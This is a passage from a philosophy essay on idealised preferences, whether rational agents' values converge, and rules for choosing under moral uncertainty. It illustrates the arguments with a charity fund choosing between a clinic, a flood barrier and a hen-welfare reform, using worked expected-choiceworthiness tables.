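Full information is the most natural choice, since someone who has it can't be missing any fact. But the altruist with full information would still have to resolve her conflicts. She might have to weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition about a case, and more facts wouldn't settle how. Carlsmith argues that if people can't work out what to want for its own sake from a few facts about the world, knowing all of them won't help. The order in which she learned the facts might also affect what she ended up wanting.

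A mind that held all the facts would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. When asked whether the patterns are conscious, this idealised self replies that the closest short answer is no. The ordinary Carlsmith could create that world or a world of happy puppies. He doesn't know whether his idealised self has seen something wonderful or gone badly wrong, and he doubts that there must be an answer.

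The second option makes the conditions more personal, but people are also conflicted about how to reflect. It also gives one set of preferences an authority that needs defending. If a woman wants her colleague to fail and wishes she didn't, both are desires, and we need a reason why the second should take priority. And if her present views about reflection settle which conditions are right, she can't be mistaken about them, although people do change their minds about how to think. For example, a person may well give up a method of reflection if she discovers that it would make her abandon something she cherishes.

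The third option is circular. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that would win under the best voting procedure. Requiring that the improved person approve of the process that produced her isn't enough, because a successfully brainwashed person would also approve of having been brainwashed.

He concludes that no ideal self has full authority over anyone. A person can treat her possible selves as advisers and trust some of them a great deal, but she has to use the values she already has to decide which ones to trust. Some of these decisions will partly create her values rather than reveal them. Her ideal selves would lack full authority even if they all agreed, since she could learn that they would all be cruel, and she could then refuse to follow them.

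A more optimistic reply is that people can improve themselves in small steps, each of which they endorse before taking it. A tired trustee can let her rested self decide whether to spend a month with the hens, and after that month she can decide what to read next. She never has to defer to a vastly enhanced mind. This is good practical advice, and it doesn't require a definition of the ideal conditions. But a long series of acceptable steps can end somewhere that the person who took the first step would have rejected, and different series could end in different places. Once the trustee has dealt with obvious problems such as tiredness and haste, which steps count as improvements is again a question about values.

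Carlsmith argues against the claim that idealised preferences *make* things good, so the argument doesn't apply to non-naturalists. Someone who offers this view as a revision of the ordinary concept of goodness can stipulate the conditions for idealising preferences, but people who prefer other conditions will get different values of *f* and *h*.

### Whether all rational people would agree

Smith needs idealised preferences to agree across people, as well as to be stable for each person. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, attributes to him the claims that there are truths about what people have reason to do only if all fully rational creatures would converge in their desires, and that we can have some confidence that they would. Sobel argues that Smith hasn't justified either claim.

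Smith supports the first claim by saying that reasons would otherwise be arbitrary. If a trustee had reason to help the hens only because she happened to start with certain desires, her having that reason would be an accident. Someone like Railton can answer that a person's good may well depend on accidents of this kind. Nobody thinks clear fluids are less good for Lonnie because a creature with a different body would need something else.

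Smith supports the second claim by appealing to the history of moral argument. People who once disagreed about slavery came to agree, and many of the remaining disputes may persist because one side defers to an authority instead of reflecting. This is some evidence, but it concerns people who already had a great deal in common, while Smith's claim covers every possible rational creature.

*convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) offers a more abstract defence. Philosophers sometimes explain a priori truths, which people can know without observation, as the beliefs everyone would reach if their opinions were as coherent and informed as possible. Smith's theory has the same form, with desires in place of beliefs, so the paper argues that anyone who expects a priori beliefs to converge should expect desires to converge too. The parallel is useful, but it doesn't show that both converge. People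 who want different things for their own sake may not have made any error, whereas mathematicians who disagree about a proof can usually find the faulty step.

Sharon Street borrows from Gibbard the example of an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the facts, reasons perfectly and has no desire that conflicts with this one. Looking for a general principle to unify his desires wouldn't change him, since he already has one. Street thinks such a character is possible and would, by his own standards, have most reason to torture people. She also stresses how unlike us he is. Actual cruel people nearly always have other attachments that can conflict with their cruelty.

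Smith has since argued that Caligula isn't fully rational. On his later view, anyone who functions perfectly as an agent must want to help agents exercise their rational capacities and not to interfere with them. If that is right, all ideal agents share at least these desires. But this view builds a fairly substantial concern for others into the idea of a good agent, and Street could reply that Caligula is an excellent agent even though he is a terrible person.

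### Evidence from people in ordinary conditions

The Caligula example shows at most that rational creatures could disagree. How much actual people would disagree under ideal conditions is partly an empirical question, but nobody has met those conditions. Researchers can only study people who are somewhat better informed or more reflective than usual, or who had different starting points.

Philosophers are one such group. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers collected answers from 1,785 of them, most of whom worked in English-speaking countries. About 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, on which some acts are wrong even if they have the best outcome. About 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, and 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. On a question closer to the hens, 48% thought it permissible to eat both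 meat and other animal products in ordinary circumstances, 26% accepted only the other products, and 18% neither.

Professional philosophers still disagree after years of reflection, even though most of those surveyed had a similar education. This should lower our confidence that reflection leads people to the same view. But we can't infer from it what they would conclude with unlimited time and full information, and philosophers also have professional reasons to find something to disagree about.

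To test how stable such opinions are, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave pairs of moral cases in varying order to 324 professional philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside academia, in a study published in 2012. In one pair, someone could save five people from a runaway trolley either by pushing a man in front of it or by diverting it towards one person. People who read about the pushing first were more likely to judge the two acts alike. The order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected the other participants. It even affected whether they later endorsed the general principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a side effect.

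In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case before answering. This didn't reduce the effect, and philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue were no less susceptible.

These results support the worry that an adviser's verdict could depend on the order in which she learned things. But unlike the participants, an ideal adviser could consider the cases in every order and notice that the order was influencing her. She would still have to decide whether pushing and diverting are alike, and the experiments don't show whether every fully informed person would decide this the same way.

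People can start from very different moral views. In a study published in 2016, H. Clark Barrett and colleagues asked 322 people from ten populations to judge stories in which someone did harm either on purpose or by accident, such as taking another person's bag from a market after mistaking it for his own. Eight of the populations were small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers and herders, and the other two were in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine. Whether the person meant to do harm mattered a great deal to participants in Los Angeles but much less to those on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

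This is a deep difference, since many philosophers have treated the importance of intentions as a fixed point of morality. It concerns how to judge people who do harm rather than which outcomes are better, so it doesn't bear directly on *f* or *h*. Part of it may come from different beliefs about whether anyone can know another person's mind, and full information could remove that part. The study shows how far apart people start, but it can't show which differences would survive reflection.

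A better test of reflection would change how much people reflect and then measure their opinions again. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer came close to this in a study published in 2020. They assigned 1,332 university students to read and discuss philosophical material either on eating meat or on giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the first group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the second. According to campus receipts, the share of larger food purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second.

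So a short period of reading and discussion can change moral opinions, and even what people eat for lunch. But it did not bring the students closer to agreement, since a group that divides 43 to 57 is more evenly split than one that divides 29 to 71. The more even split could be a stage on the way to consensus, or the students who were open to the argument may already have changed their minds. It is also hard to separate the effect of reflection from the effect of hearing mainly one side, since the material was meant to challenge meat-eating.

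Together, the studies make it hard to assume that idealised preferences would converge, but they can't rule it out. They are a bigger problem for a view that needs exact agreement about weights than for one that needs agreement only on clear cases.

### Agreement with and without moral facts

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that convergence is unlikely, meaning that most people with power probably wouldn't both come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it, even if very capable AI systems could help them reflect. They think this is so whether or not there are moral facts, though one might expect such facts to draw people together.

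They begin by discounting the agreement that already exists. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences can both support a clinic, but they would want increasingly different things if they had much greater power to shape lives. People also have reasons to conform, as when the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government. And people have not yet reflected very much, so their agreement now is little evidence that they would still agree after much more reflection.

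Suppose there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people would then be more likely to agree in their moral beliefs. But the truth might seem strange or demanding to most of them, so they might not want to act on it. If moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, people who like their present lives have a reason to avoid learning the truth; otherwise, people could learn it and carry on as before.

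If there are no objective moral facts, the gap between what morality requires and what people want is smaller, but there is less to make people's idealised preferences agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that ethics then has many "free parameters", settings that neither logic nor the facts determine. Two people could both become utilitarians who value only pleasure and still disagree about what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it and how to compare them. The method of reflection also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give simplicity. They add that a subjectivist can't easily appeal to one objectively correct method, since people usually become subjectivists because they doubt objective correctness.

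The trustees' formula has only two free parameters. Even if all three trustees became utilitarians and agreed that *f* is 1, they would still need to agree on how bad a hen's suffering is compared with the loss of a healthy human year.

For a complete account of the good, the second half of the argument seems stronger than the first. If people came to agree about what was good but ignored it, they would have the account and lack only the will to use it. Moorhouse and MacAskill count this as a failure because they want to know how the future will go. They also set a very high standard for agreement because they think small moral differences could lose most of the future's value. People who disagreed about the best possible experience might still agree about nearly every choice a charitable fund now faces.

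### If the answers diverge

Suppose the three trustees went through the best reflection available and kept their current weights. A defender of idealised preferences could respond that the good is relative to each trustee, so that grant A is best relative to the first, B relative to the second and C relative to the third. This is quite natural for questions about how one person should live, and Norlin notes that a theory can require full information and still make the good relative to each person. But the fund can make only one grant, so even after each trustee learned what her own values implied, they would still have to settle whose values to follow. This response also requires each trustee to have only one ideal self, which Sobel and Carlsmith give reason to doubt.

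Alternatively, one outcome could count as better only if everyone's ideal self would prefer it. Yudkowsky's proposal has this form, since his AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. On this rule, none of the three grants would be better than any other, because the trustees would disagree about every pair. But if the barrier gave future people 250 healthy years instead of 150, grant B would score 125 for the first trustee and 250 for each of the others. A would still score 100 for everyone, and C would score at most 200, so all three trustees would put B first despite disagreeing about *f* and *h*.

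How much this rule can settle depends on whom "everyone" includes. Carlsmith thinks hardly any of his possible ideal selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, so they would agree on a good deal even if they disagreed about what the best world contains. If "everyone" means all human beings, they might still agree on a fair amount. If it means every possible coherent agent, it includes Caligula, and his disagreement is enough to stop the relief of suffering from counting as an improvement. A defender of the rule who leaves him out has to justify doing so without evaluative words such as "cruel".

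The third response is that there is no fact about which outcome is better where ideal selves diverge. In its modest form, this applies only to the disputed comparisons, so it could still be a fact that B is better with 250 years even if there is no fact about which grant is best with 150. Smith's version goes further, because he thinks claims about reasons are claims about what *all* fully rational creatures would want. If Caligula is fully rational, then on Smith's analysis it is false that the trustees have any reason to relieve the hens' suffering.

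## How to choose while uncertain which account is right

The fund has to make its grant before anyone settles these questions, so a trustee who is unsure which account is right needs some way to choose. MacAskill and colleagues propose a rule modelled on the standard one for factual uncertainty. For each moral theory that she takes seriously, the trustee needs her *credence* in it, meaning how confident she is, from 0 to 1, that it is true. She also needs each option's *choiceworthiness* on that theory, meaning how strong the reasons for the option would be if the theory were true. (The fund has promised nothing to anyone, so here this is just how good the outcome would be.) The expected choiceworthiness of an option X is then

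*p*₁ × *c*₁(X) + *p*₂ × *c*₂(X) + *p*₃ × *c*₃(X) + …

where *p*₁ is her credence in theory 1 and *c*₁(X) is how choiceworthy X is on that theory. She should choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose a fourth trustee joins the board and divides her credence among three theories:

| Theory | Credence | A (clinic) | B (barrier) | C (hens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-only: only people now alive count | 0.35 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
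| All-people: future people count equally (*f* = 1) | 0.45 | 100 | 150 | 0 |
| Hens-too: hens also count (*f* = 1, *h* = 0.03) | 0.20 | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 100 | 97.5 | 60 |

The clinic comes out slightly ahead, although it is the best grant on only one of the theories and she thinks that theory is probably false. Its 100 years count in full on every theory, whereas there is a 35% chance that the barrier's 150 years don't count at all.

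### Following the likeliest theory

A simpler rule is to act on whichever theory seems most likely to be true. The new trustee would then fund the barrier, because she considers the all-people theory the most likely.

MacAskill and colleagues object that this rule depends on how we count theories. Suppose the trustee notices that the all-people theory has two versions, which differ only about people living more than a million years from now. She finds them equally plausible, so each gets a credence of 0.225. The present-only theory is now the most likely, so under the rule she should fund the clinic, even though she has learned nothing that bears on the grants.

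Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, would treat two theories as one if the person is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. This deals with distinctions that could never matter, but many could matter occasionally. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The versions differ slightly in how much extra weight they give, which matters only in a few rare cases. On all 98, an equal distribution is better than a slightly larger but unequal one. She is therefore 98% sure she should choose the equal distribution, yet under the rule she should choose the unequal one.

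She could instead choose whichever *option* is most likely to be right. That avoids the problem of counting theories, but she would still be ignoring how much is at stake. In another of the book's examples, a doctor has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. Giving the woman all of it would save her life but leave her disabled, at a welfare level of 50. Giving the chimpanzee all of it would cure him completely, at 100, and splitting it would leave each at 49. The doctor thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

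| | Chimpanzee counts for nothing | Chimpanzee counts fully | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the woman | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the medicine is slightly wrong on both views, so it has no chance of being the right option. It still seems sensible, because either alternative could be a serious mistake.

A more direct argument also supports handling moral and factual uncertainty in the same way. Someone deciding whether to eat chicken may be sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She may not know whether her uncertainty is about what chickens experience, which is a factual question, or about what it takes to be a person in the morally relevant sense. It would be odd if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat the chicken.

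It can make sense to speak of the chance that a moral claim is true even if moral truths are necessary. The thousandth decimal digit of π is also necessarily what it is, yet someone who hasn't worked it out can reasonably pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7.

### Putting the theories on one scale

The rule assumes that a unit of value on one theory is worth the same as a unit on another. Suppose we multiply the hens-too figures by 5, giving 500, 750 and 1,500. The new figures state the theory equally well, since the gap between B and C is still three times the gap between A and B. But the totals are now 180 for A, 217.5 for B and 300 for C, so the rule recommends the farming reform.

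If we multiply by *k* instead of 5, A wins when *k* is below 1.25, B wins between 1.25 and 2.25, and C wins above 2.25. The hens-too theory doesn't specify what *k* should be. This is the problem of intertheoretic comparison, which means comparing how much is at stake in a choice according to two theories.

The value of *k* depends on how we read the hens-too theory. We could take all three theories to agree about the value of a healthy year for someone now alive, in which case *k* is 1 and the hens-too theory adds concern for hens without taking any away from people. But we could also read it as dividing the same amount of concern among more creatures, so that a human year matters less than it does on the other theories. MacAskill and colleagues raise the same question about prioritarianism, which could be utilitarianism with extra concern for the worse-off or with less concern for the better-off.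 The formula is the same either way.

Finding a point of agreement between two theories doesn't always put them on a common scale. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one, so we might treat saving one person as the common unit. Suppose prioritarians value a life at the square root of its length, and a drug would give a patient nine more years. If she is 16, the drug does 9 units of good for a utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for a prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian ones. If she is 64, it does √73 − √64, or about 0.54, for a prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones, which contradicts the first conversion.

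When there is no fact about how theories compare, MacAskill and colleagues want to give them "equal say", so that a theory's influence depends only on how likely it is. Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. Sepielli objects that this is arbitrary, since we could just as well equate the best option and the average one. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the theories' *variance*, a measure of how spread out their scores are:

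1. For each theory, subtract the average score from the score of each option.
2. Divide the results by the theory's standard deviation, which is the square root of its variance.
3. Multiply by the credences and add, as before.

On the hens-too theory, the average score is 183.3 and the standard deviation is about 85, so C gets (300 − 183.3) ÷ 85, or about 1.37. Multiplying the theory's figures by 5 also multiplies the average and the standard deviation by 5, so C still gets 1.37, and *k* no longer matters.

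One reason to use variance is that it is half the average squared difference in value between two options picked at random. A typical choice between two options therefore matters about equally under theories with equal variance. Lockhart's method uses only the best and worst options and doesn't account for how the rest are spread between them.

Some theories only rank options, so there is no spread to measure. For these, MacAskill and colleagues borrow the Borda rule from voting theory, which scores an option by how many others it beats minus how many beat it. The methods give the new trustee quite different advice:

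| Method | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest theory | | | | B |
| Expected choiceworthiness, original figures | 100 | 97.5 | 60 | A |
| Expected choiceworthiness, hens-too figures × 5 | 180 | 217.5 | 300 | C |
| Lockhart's method, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.20 | A |
| Equal variance | 0.42 | 0.16 | −0.57 | A |
| Borda rule | 0.30 | 0.55 | −0.85 | B |

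One problem with equalising the variance over only the available options is that adding a bad option can change the choice between the others. Suppose there is a fourth grant, for a dam that would cause people now alive to lose 400 healthy years and people not yet born to gain 400. It scores −400 on the present-only theory and 0 on the other two, so it is the worst or joint worst option on every theory. But it greatly increases the spread of scores on the present-only theory, so after rescaling, that theory has much less influence over the choice between the clinic and the barrier, and the method switches from A to B. We could avoid this by equalising the variance over every choice that anyone could face, but then we would need a way to list and weight them all.

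The appeal to equal say is also open to question, since theories can't be treated unfairly as people can. MacAskill and colleagues accept this, and recommend equal say only when there is no fact about how the theories compare. If much more is at stake in this choice when hens' suffering counts, then shrinking the hens-too scores misrepresents that theory. A year of present life seems a natural enough common unit for these three theories, so the original calculation is probably the best guide. However, its result is sensitive to *k*, because the barrier scores higher than the clinic once *k* passes 1.25.

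### Using one's own desires

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, attributes the problem to using the theories' own figures. Decision theory normally starts from what a person wants, so Makins suggests that the trustee ask how much she would want each option *supposing* a given theory were true. For each option, she then weights these desires by her credence in each theory and adds them up.

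His example is a lottery winner who has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory and 0.6 in a theory that puts family first. On the impartial theory, giving the money to a malaria charity scores 1,000 and giving it to relatives scores 10. On the family theory, the scores are 40 and 60. The expected totals are 424 for the charity and 40 for the relatives. But suppose that even if she were convinced of the impartial theory, she would want to help the charity only a little more than her relatives, say by 60 to 50. Suppose also that if she were convinced of the family theory, her desires would match its scores. The expected totals are then 48 for the charity and 56 for the relatives.

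This puts everything on one scale, because all the desires belong to one person. It also works for moral views that provide no numbers. The Ten Commandments don't specify how much worse it is to lie than to covet, but someone can still consider how much she would want to avoid lying if the commandments were binding. Richard Bradley has argued that it is confused to compare desires held under different suppositions. Makins replies that people do this all the time, for instance when they say they would like to go to the beach if it were sunny but not if it rained.

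Makins's proposal makes the calculation possible by basing it on what the trustee would care about instead of on what is good. On this view, a trustee who wouldn't care about hens even if she were convinced that they mattered could rationally ignore them. Makins accepts this, because the rule is meant to help people pursue what they want, and they may still deserve moral criticism for wanting it. That position is consistent, but the trustees wanted to know how to do as much good as they could while unsure what is good, and a trustee's indifference to hens is no evidence about how to do that.

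### Enormous stakes and no stakes

Even if all theories share a scale, a very unlikely theory can decide the outcome. Suppose the new trustee has a credence of 0.0001 in a theory on which relieving one hen is worth 1,000 years of healthy human life. Grant C scores 10 million on that theory, which adds 1,000 to its expected total. The reform then beats the clinic by about 1,060 to 100, although she is 99.99% sure that the theory is false. Her credence would have to fall below about four in a million for the clinic to win.

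Makins calls this *swamping* and distinguishes it from the problem of infinite stakes. If an option is infinitely good on one theory and infinitely bad on another, its expected choiceworthiness is undefined. In the hen example, the sum is well defined, but the answer seems unreasonable.

Swamping is hard to remove because it comes from the feature that made the rule attractive, which is that it gives weight to high stakes even when they are unlikely. People wear seatbelts for the same reason, though they probably won't crash, and so does the doctor who splits the medicine. Equalising the variance would limit the unlikely theory's influence on any score to less than 0.0002. But if that theory agrees with the others about the value of a present human year, rescaling it misrepresents what it implies.

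On Makins's approach, only someone who would have extreme desires if she accepted the theory has to base her choice on it. He points out that this may not help people who think moral judgements always produce overriding motivation, because on their view anyone who accepted the theory would have desires as extreme as its claims. Makins replies that these people should perhaps be less troubled by swamping.

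The opposite difficulty comes from error theory, the view that nothing matters and so no grant is better than any other. The simplest way to include it is to score every option at zero. If the new trustee has a credence of 0.5 in it and halves her other credences, the totals become 50, 48.75 and 30, and the order stays the same. But equal scores imply that the three outcomes are *equally* good, and an error theorist may say instead that they have no value to compare. Each sum then has an undefined term and is itself undefined, even if the trustee's credence in error theory is one in a billion. MacAskill has called this the "infectiousness" of nihilism.

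If a view doesn't compare the options, it is reasonable to leave it out and choose using the theories that do. This works for a view that ranks nothing. It is harder to apply to a theory that compares human lives with each other but holds that hens' suffering can't be compared with them, because that theory should count when the options affect only humans but not when one of them affects hens. Makins's approach doesn't simply leave out a view that ranks nothing, because a trustee might still want the hens to stop suffering even if she supposed that nothing mattered morally.

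### Whether the uncertainty should count at all

Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman reject the whole project. They think that what someone morally ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on how likely she thinks each theory is. If the hens-too theory is true and ranks C first, the trustee ought to fund C, even if she thinks the theory is very unlikely. MacAskill and colleagues reply to several of their arguments.

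Weatherson argues that someone who hedges between moral theories is a kind of fetishist, because she cares about doing the right thing *as such*, whereas a good person cares about the patients and the hens. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a good person can care about both, and that someone who learned she was acting wrongly and wasn't bothered would be missing something. They also point out that Weatherson thinks people may reasonably avoid an act because it might be cowardly. If so, someone unsure whether machismo is a virtue or a vice has a reason to prefer an act that is merely compassionate, and her moral uncertainty would affect what it is reasonable for her to do.

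Weatherson also argues that if moral uncertainty mattered, uncertainty about one's own good would matter in the same way, and he thinks it doesn't. In his example, Bob knows he won't enjoy the paintings in a gallery on his way home. He thinks it unlikely but possible that appreciating beauty is good for people whether or not they enjoy it. He would lose nothing by going in, but walking past doesn't seem to be a mistake. MacAskill and colleagues suspect that we still imagine Bob giving something up by going in, because he could be doing something more enjoyable. They think that if he had two equally long routes home and one went past beautiful buildings, it would make sense for him to take that one in case appreciating them is good for him.

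Harman argues that someone who does a terrible thing is still to blame even if she sincerely believes it is right, because failing to see what is wrong with the act is a way of not caring enough about it. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone doesn't excuse anyone, but they think the doctor is different, since she has examined all the evidence and arguments available to her and still can't tell whether the chimpanzee counts. They seem right about the doctor. But whether someone deserves blame for an act is a separate question from whether she ought to have done it, so their reply doesn't quite address Harman's main claim.

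Another objection is that the trustee could also be unsure which rule for handling moral uncertainty is right. She would then need a rule for choosing among those rules, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues reply that human beings run out of doubts after a few levels. They add that every principle for handling moral uncertainty, even "Deal with moral uncertainty however you see fit", applies to some people who don't accept it.

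The strongest reply is probably a comparison with medical facts. Suppose a patient has one of two conditions, and his doctor thinks them equally likely. One drug would cure the first condition but kill him if he has the second, another would do the reverse, and a third would almost completely cure either. In one sense, the doctor ought to give the drug that would in fact cure him completely. But in another sense, she clearly ought to give the third drug, even though she knows it isn't the best one. Anyone who accepts this second sense of "ought" for medical facts needs a reason to reject it for moral ones. Weatherson and Harman may be right that moral uncertainty doesn't change what people ought to do in the first sense. But trustees who don't know which theory is true can't use that sense to decide what to do.

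### What the credences are about

So far the new trustee's 0.20 has been her confidence that the hens-too theory is *true*. In *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, Gloor questions whether someone can be morally uncertain and also confident that there is a moral truth. A moral realist, as Gloor uses the term, believes in a moral reality that doesn't depend on who is speaking. For a realist, being morally uncertain means having an unclear view of that reality, and it is hard to see why someone with an unclear view should be sure that anything is there. Gloor concludes that a morally uncertain person should either doubt realism or reject it.

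Gloor considers three replies. One is that some moral claims, such as "Torturing innocent children is wrong", are self-evident and prove that there are moral facts, even if we can never know the others. Gloor finds the idea of permanently unknowable moral facts unintelligible and adds that they would make no practical difference.

A realist could reply more modestly by keeping the self-evident claims and adding only that there *may* be further moral truths. Gloor accepts this but thinks it gives realists very little. Agreement that torturing children is wrong is no evidence that questions about population ethics or the hens have a correct answer.

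The remaining reply is that people can see the outline of a thing without seeing it clearly. Someone who glimpses a big grey animal behind a bush can be sure it is there without knowing whether it is an elephant, a hippo or a rhino. Early chemists and mathematicians were arguably in a similar position. Gloor answers that those fields have since developed agreed methods, whereas moral philosophers still disagree about the foundations, and there may be nothing more definite to find than the blurred outline. Gloor would be persuaded by a good argument that sophisticated people reasoning under ideal conditions would agree.

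Gloor is right that being unsure about *h* gives the trustee no reason to believe that there is a correct *h*. But some realists have other reasons for believing in moral facts. For example, if Enoch is right that nobody can deliberate without believing in normative facts, someone could be confident that there are moral facts and very unsure of their content. These attitudes are in tension only if general arguments of this kind fail. Even then, Gloor allows one small exception for someone who trusts an expert's word that realism is true.

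In a later essay, *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* (2022), Gloor proposes replacing the phrase "moral uncertainty" with a separate term for each of the three conditions it often covers. The trustee's 0.20 means something different in each condition.

If the trustee is *deferring to moral reflection*, the 0.20 is her estimate of the chance that she would accept the hens-too theory if she were perfectly wise and informed. She can be right or wrong about this, so the expected choiceworthiness rule applies much as it does to a factual prediction.

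But Gloor doesn't think everyone should defer completely. Choosing how to reflect already takes judgement about values. If the trustee is qualified to make that choice now, Gloor sees no reason why she couldn't also form some firm convictions about ethics.

If her values are *under-defined*, she might reflect many times from the same starting point and accept the hens-too theory a fifth of the time. The 0.20 would then measure how divided she is. She could still weight the theories by 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 as a compromise among her own inclinations, but she could also decide that hens matter to her without ignoring any evidence.

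The remaining condition is *metaethical uncertainty*, in particular doubt about whether realism is true. Some people respond by wagering on realism. They act as if it were true, even if they think it unlikely, because they think their actions matter much less if it is false. This resembles treating the view that nothing matters as an abstention. If the trustee has a credence of 0.05 in realism and thinks nothing matters otherwise, only her guesses about the realist's moral facts affect her choice.

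Someone who would care about the hens either way has no reason to accept the wager. Gloor says that the version that relies on non-naturalism begs the question, and that the naturalist version seems more reasonable, but only for people who don't already have moral convictions.

Realism and its denial are also not the only possibilities. Wei Dai, in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, lists six that seem plausible, without choosing among them. They would leave the trustee unsure about different things:

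| Alternative, with Dai's label | What the trustee would be unsure about |
|---|---|
| There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings come to share those values (realist and internalist) | The one correct *f* and *h* |
| There are such facts, but most beings end up with a mixture of those values and their own (realist and externalist) | The one correct *f* and *h*, which she might only partly act on |
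| There are no such facts, but there are facts about how to turn emotions and intuitions into consistent preferences (relativist) | The *f* and *h* that correctly translate her own feelings |
| There are no facts of either kind, but each person's reflection leads to a single result (subjectivist) | The *f* and *h* that she would settle on |
| There are no facts of either kind, and the result of reflection depends on accidents, such as whether she drank a cup of coffee first (moral anti-realist) | Nothing, since she has no single *f* and *h* to discover |
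| There are no normative facts at all, even about what is rational (normative anti-realist) | Nothing, and there is also no correct rule for choosing |

The relativist thinks the trustee could reflect, reach a stable view and still be wrong about her own values. The subjectivist thinks she couldn't, because her values are whatever stable view she reaches.

The trustee could also divide her credence among these six alternatives. On any of the first four, her credence in the hens-too theory is at least a guess about something. The sixth also threatens the rule that she should maximise expected choiceworthiness, because that rule is a claim about what is rational. Dai suggests that the sixth could be true if no decision theory did better than all its rivals in every situation and there was no agreed way to say which did best overall. She could then still add up her table and fund the clinic,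 but she couldn't call a colleague irrational if he preferred to follow the most likely theory and fund the barrier.

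## What a complete account would settle

The rules for handling moral uncertainty are meant for people who lack a complete account of the good. Suppose the trustees now have one. It gives *f* as 1 and *h* as 0.02, the additive formula needs no corrections, and everyone on the board knows this. Grant A scores 100, B 150 and C 200, so the first two trustees have to admit they were backing the wrong grant.

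They could still argue about the grants, but only about the facts. An engineer might convince them that the barrier would give future people 230 healthy years, which would make B the best. A vet might find that the reform would reach only 6,000 hens. C would then score 120, and B would again come first. Some of the facts, particularly what hens feel, are hard to discover. But more information would help, as it never did with *f* and *h*.

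The fourth trustee could throw away most of her table, because only one theory would be left and she would no longer need to put different theories on a common scale.

This depends on her being certain. If her credence in the account is 0.8, and the other 0.2 goes to the view that only people now alive count, the expected totals are 100 for A, 120 for B and 160 for C, which suggests she should still fund C. But these totals assume that both theories measure value on the same scale. If we multiply the present-only figures by *k*, A's total becomes 80 + 20*k*, which is more than C's once *k* passes 4. And if her credence in the account is below 0.5, A wins even when *k* is 1. So publishing the true account would not end moral uncertainty unless people were also sure that it was true.

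### When the facts are unknown

Even certainty about the account would not always tell people what to do. Frank Jackson's best-known example, which Mason (2013) discusses in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, concerns a doctor called Jill. Like the doctor who doesn't know which of two conditions a patient has, she must choose among three drugs. A safe one is very likely to relieve John's minor skin complaint without curing it completely. Of the other two, X and Y, one would cure him and the other would kill him. With some illustrative numbers, and treating the relief as certain, her choice looks like this:

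| | If X is the cure | If Y is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drug | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Drug X | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| Drug Y | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

Jill knows what every outcome is worth. She also knows that the safe drug is not the best one, since in each column some other drug scores 20 higher, but she should still give John the safe drug.

A complete account need not assign numbers, but one that only ranked outcomes would help Jill less. She would learn from it that a cure is better than relief and that relief is better than death. Suppose, though, that the wrong drug left John with a slightly worse rash, worth 70, instead of killing him. The ranking would be the same, with the wrong drug last, but X and Y would each have an expected value of 85, and Jill should probably take the gamble. She therefore needs to know how large the differences between outcomes are,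 as well as their order. An account could supply this by ranking gambles as well as outcomes, but it would then have to fix how much risk is acceptable, which seems to be a question about choosing rather than about which outcomes are better.

Jackson holds that people ought to maximise expected value, using the true values of the outcomes and their own probabilities. Risberg, in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, objects that the true values can be just as obscure to Jill as the effects of the drugs. Jackson's rule would then have the same fault he found in the rule "Do whatever will in fact be best". A known account of the good would answer this objection, because Jill could learn the values from it.

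A complete account of the good would not show that Jackson's rule is right. Fred Feldman thinks the right act in cases like Jill's is the one that would actually turn out best. Mason disagrees, but doesn't think the example alone refutes him. Mason also allows that it may sometimes be better to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, for instance when the risks fall mainly on one person. Two doctors who agreed about the value of every outcome could therefore still disagree about what to prescribe.

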